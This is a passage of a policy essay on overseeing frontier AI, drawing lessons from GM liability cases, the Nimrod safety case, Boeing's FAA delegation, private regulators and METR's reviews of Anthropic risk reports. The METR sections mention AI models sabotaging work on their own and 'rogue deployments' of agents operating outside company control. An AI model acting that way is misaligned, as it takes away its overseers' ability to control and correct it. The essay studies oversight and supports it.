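| An analysis by an engineer, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| An analysis, plus an explanation of how similar studies had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

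At $3 million per life, the change would have cost $40 million and saved lives worth $30 million, so the company in the third row followed the government's method in rejecting it. Its median penalty was still ten times that of a company that hadn't done the calculation. Viscusi suspects that jurors treated the $3 million as a figure their award should exceed. Explaining to jurors why companies do such studies only lowered the median to what it was with no study.

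These results may exaggerate the danger in a real trial, because the participants read a short summary and answered individually. *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (Vidmar, 2004) criticises a book of similar experiments for giving mock jurors brief, one-sided cases. In one case, only two of the thirteen sentences gave the manufacturer's side. Viscusi co-wrote the book, and Exxon largely funded it. Vidmar also found that Florida's state courts made only about 23 punitive awards a year from 1989 to 1998, fewer than two of them in product liability cases.

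But a company's lawyers worry about the worst case as well as the average one. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people who had been severely burned. The claimants' lawyers relied on a 1973 memo in which a GM engineer had calculated that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," one juror told reporters. A judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

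By 2014, GM was telling staff to avoid the word "defect". Employees called it the "GM nod" when people in a meeting agreed to action that nobody intended to take. The company had hidden a faulty ignition switch from its regulator for at least seven years, and at least 13 people had died. Viscusi thinks fear of lawsuits probably helped create this culture, but he acknowledges that nobody has established the link.

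### Ways to make candour cheaper

Under Viscusi's proposal, claimants couldn't introduce a company's risk analysis in court if the analysis followed the federal method, though the company could still use it in its defence. The company would lose this protection if the analysis had favoured a precaution that the company didn't take.

This works better for cars than for frontier AI, where the developer would have to choose a probability nobody knows and the rule would reward it for choosing a low one. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would halve the yearly risk of a $100 billion catastrophe. If the developer puts that risk at 1 in 10,000, the safeguard prevents an expected $5 million of damage a year and fails the test, so claimants can't use the analysis. If the developer puts it at 1 in 1,000, the safeguard prevents an expected $50 million a year and passes, so the developer loses its protection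 unless it pays for the safeguard.

A narrower privilege looks more promising. Since 2005, American federal law has protected the error analyses that hospitals prepare for specialist patient safety organisations, but patients can still get their medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect staff discussions of why a safeguard failed, while leaving test results, logs and warnings available to claimants. Lawyers would argue about the boundary, and some companies would try to label everything as discussion.

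Companies could also file their analyses confidentially. Viscusi suggests car makers might send theirs to the Department of Transportation for approval. The regulator would learn more, but an injured person might never find out that the company knew about the danger. A judge should therefore be able to open the file after serious harm.

Penalties for omissions are also necessary, and they have to reflect the chance of getting caught. GM paid the maximum fine of $35 million for not reporting the switch defect, while a recall would have cost about $100 million. Viscusi calculates that a penalty valuing the 13 deaths at $9.1 million each would have been $118 million. If GM had only a one in ten chance of getting caught, the right penalty would be $1.18 billion. By that standard, California's limit of $1 million per violation gives an AI developer little reason to record a bad result.

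The best combination is probably to penalize omissions heavily and give relief from punitive damages for full disclosure. Viscusi's mock jurors were deciding punitive damages, so this relief would remove the penalty he measured, but not the fear of a large compensation claim.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. The aircraft had a safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems had written for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005.

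The government asked a senior barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. In his 2009 review he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the deaths. Most of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and didn't make this clear to the ministry when it handed over the work. The safety case rated fuel leaks as improbable, although the ministry's fault records showed about 40 a year across the fleet. The ministry had put a fairly junior official in charge with too little supervision. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, endorsed the work without properly reading BAE's reports.

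An AI developer could easily make the same assumption about a model that had run for months without a disaster. Agreeing a method beforehand wouldn't prevent this, because BAE and the ministry already had a procedure for identifying and classifying hazards and didn't follow it properly.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written with more involvement from the people who operate the equipment. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would look for danger instead of reassurance. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry considered and rejected risk cases. A new name would probably have changed little. A more practical remedy would be to list every unresolved hazard on the first page, with the name of the person who accepted it. The reviewer should then check a random selection of claims against the original data, since anyone who had looked up the fuel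 leaks would have found the error.

Before testing, a regulator can also ask the developer what result would make it withhold the model. If managers can't name one, they have probably already decided to release the model.

### When the regulator has its own reasons to agree

Some governments offer favourable tax treatment to attract employers, so a tax authority may not bargain very hard. In rulings from 1991 and 2007, Ireland let two Apple companies attribute most of their profits to head offices that had no employees and existed only on paper. The European Commission decided in 2016 that this was illegal state aid and ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion plus interest. Ireland joined Apple in fighting the order, even though it would have received the money. The EU's Court of Justice ruled for the Commission in September 2024.

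The Commission lost similar cases over Luxembourg's tax rulings for Fiat in 2022 and Amazon in 2023. In Fiat's case, the court held that the Commission had applied its own version of the arm's length principle when it should have started from Luxembourg's tax law. A second body that reviews AI agreements would likewise need a standard in law, such as a minimum set of tests. Without one, it could say only that an agreement looked unusually lenient, which would prove little because even approved bank models can differ by a factor of three.

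The second review should also come early. The Commission ordered repayment 25 years after Ireland's first ruling and nine years after its second, so Apple got little of the certainty that advance agreement is supposed to provide. A reviewing body could have, say, 60 days to object before an AI agreement took effect.

Publication would help outsiders notice favours. Since 2017, EU tax authorities have automatically exchanged summaries of their cross-border rulings, but the public can't see them. An AI regulator could publish the agreed method, the pass marks and its reasons, while withholding the test questions and anything useful to an attacker. A rival developer could then complain if another company got an easier test.

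### Boeing's employees and the FAA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it authorises some employees of manufacturers to do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing employees did this for the 737 MAX, which had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

Late in the design, Boeing increased how far its MCAS software could move the horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA staff responsible for the aircraft didn't know about the change. The software contributed to crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 that killed 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

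The delegated employees depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. Congressional investigators found a 2016 company survey in which 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

Other countries had largely relied on the FAA's approval, so having several regulators added little independent checking. After the crashes, the EU's regulator did its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. A second AI regulator that only reads the first one's report will probably miss the same things, so it should repeat some of the tests itself.

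In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who do certification work on its behalf, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them. It also barred the FAA from delegating the approval of critical design features until the agency had checked the company's assumptions about how people would react to them. An AI regulator will also have to delegate, at least at first. It could let the developer run routine tests but judge any new dangerous ability itself. Material changes made to the model after the regulator's review should require its approval.

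### Private regulators with a government licence

If governments can't hire enough experts, they could require developers to pay private ones. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) develop a proposal they first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. They argue that legislators are too slow to write technical rules for AI, but that leaving the rules to industry bodies lets private companies decide how much risk the public should bear.

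Their system would work like this:

1. The government sets the outcome. It could be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent bank transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences and show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which writes detailed requirements and checks compliance.
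4. The government audits the private regulators and sets rules to make them compete fairly.

A private regulator of banks, for instance, might build software that automatically samples transactions and tests a bank's AI systems. Hadfield and Clark think competition would encourage private regulators to develop such tools, and they doubt governments would build them. One regulator could also hold licences in several countries. Hadfield and Clark's scheme would require companies to use a private regulator, whereas Dean Ball's is voluntary.

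Like Ball's certifiers, though, these regulators might compete for customers by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. The banks issuing the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. Frontier AI has very few developers, so a private regulator with two equally large clients would lose half its income if it upset one of them enough to leave.

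Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would audit the private regulators against the required outcome. That could work for fraud, because officials can count fraudulent transactions. But the worst AI risks are catastrophes that haven't happened, so officials would have to judge the private regulator by its procedures, and might see only well-kept paperwork. Hadfield and Clark concede that their model won't suit every circumstance. Catastrophes from frontier AI look like one of the hardest cases for it.

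Reviews can become much more accurate when the company under review no longer chooses and pays the reviewer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

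The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. An inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but two honest experts may disagree about whether an AI safety argument is sound. Still, a regulator could copy the experiment's main features by charging developers a levy, assigning the reviewers (which California's November report suggests considering), and having another team repeat a random sample of the tests.

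### What METR's reviews of Anthropic have achieved

METR, the nonprofit that measured GPT-5.6 Sol, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. It says developers don't pay it for such work, though they have given it free access to models. METR therefore has less reason than a paid auditor to please developers, but it still needs their cooperation.

In the first review, METR (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models might take on their own. Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and a draft critique by its internal review team. It also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees, according to the full review. METR agreed with the conclusion about the level of risk but had doubts about some of the argument and evidence.

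The second review, in March 2026, covered the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. This time Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR also saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR assessed whether Anthropic had good reasons for the redactions, whether they were fairly balanced against the public's interest in transparency, and whether they were material. This is useful because readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the missing part matters.

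Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it. METR (2026) assessed the 11 February version and then the 3 March version, and published both reviews with an appendix explaining the differences between them. It expected Anthropic to change the public report to match the content of the March version. In May, Anthropic similarly revised a section of another report during METR's review, on the risk that its models could automate research and development. METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, and promised another if Anthropic's final changes affected its opinion.

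The reviews therefore seem to have improved the documents, though Anthropic might have made some of the changes anyway. Evidence that they changed what Anthropic did with its models is harder to find. The first review appeared about five months after Opus 4, and the second about five weeks after Opus 4.6, so neither could have delayed the release of the model it covered. METR was also mostly checking an argument that Anthropic had written, so it could more easily miss a danger that Anthropic hadn't considered.

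For METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations. METR looked at risks from the companies' internal use of AI, including "rogue deployments", in which AI agents operate without the company's authorisation or control. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

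All of this depends on reviewers being invited. Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect its public mission, could have requested an external review of the report but had not, and thinks it should do so next time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic appears to have started by giving METR staff access to its offices and internal systems. OpenAI has run a pilot but doesn't seem to have announced a permanent arrangement. No law yet requires either company to continue.

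An embedded evaluator can read the original test results before anyone turns them into a report, and might notice a problem like the Nimrod's 40 fuel leaks a year. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions, and may soften their criticism if the company can end their access at any time. A contract could reduce both problems by requiring new evaluators every year or two, guaranteeing their access for a fixed term, and letting them tell the regulator directly if the company ends it early.
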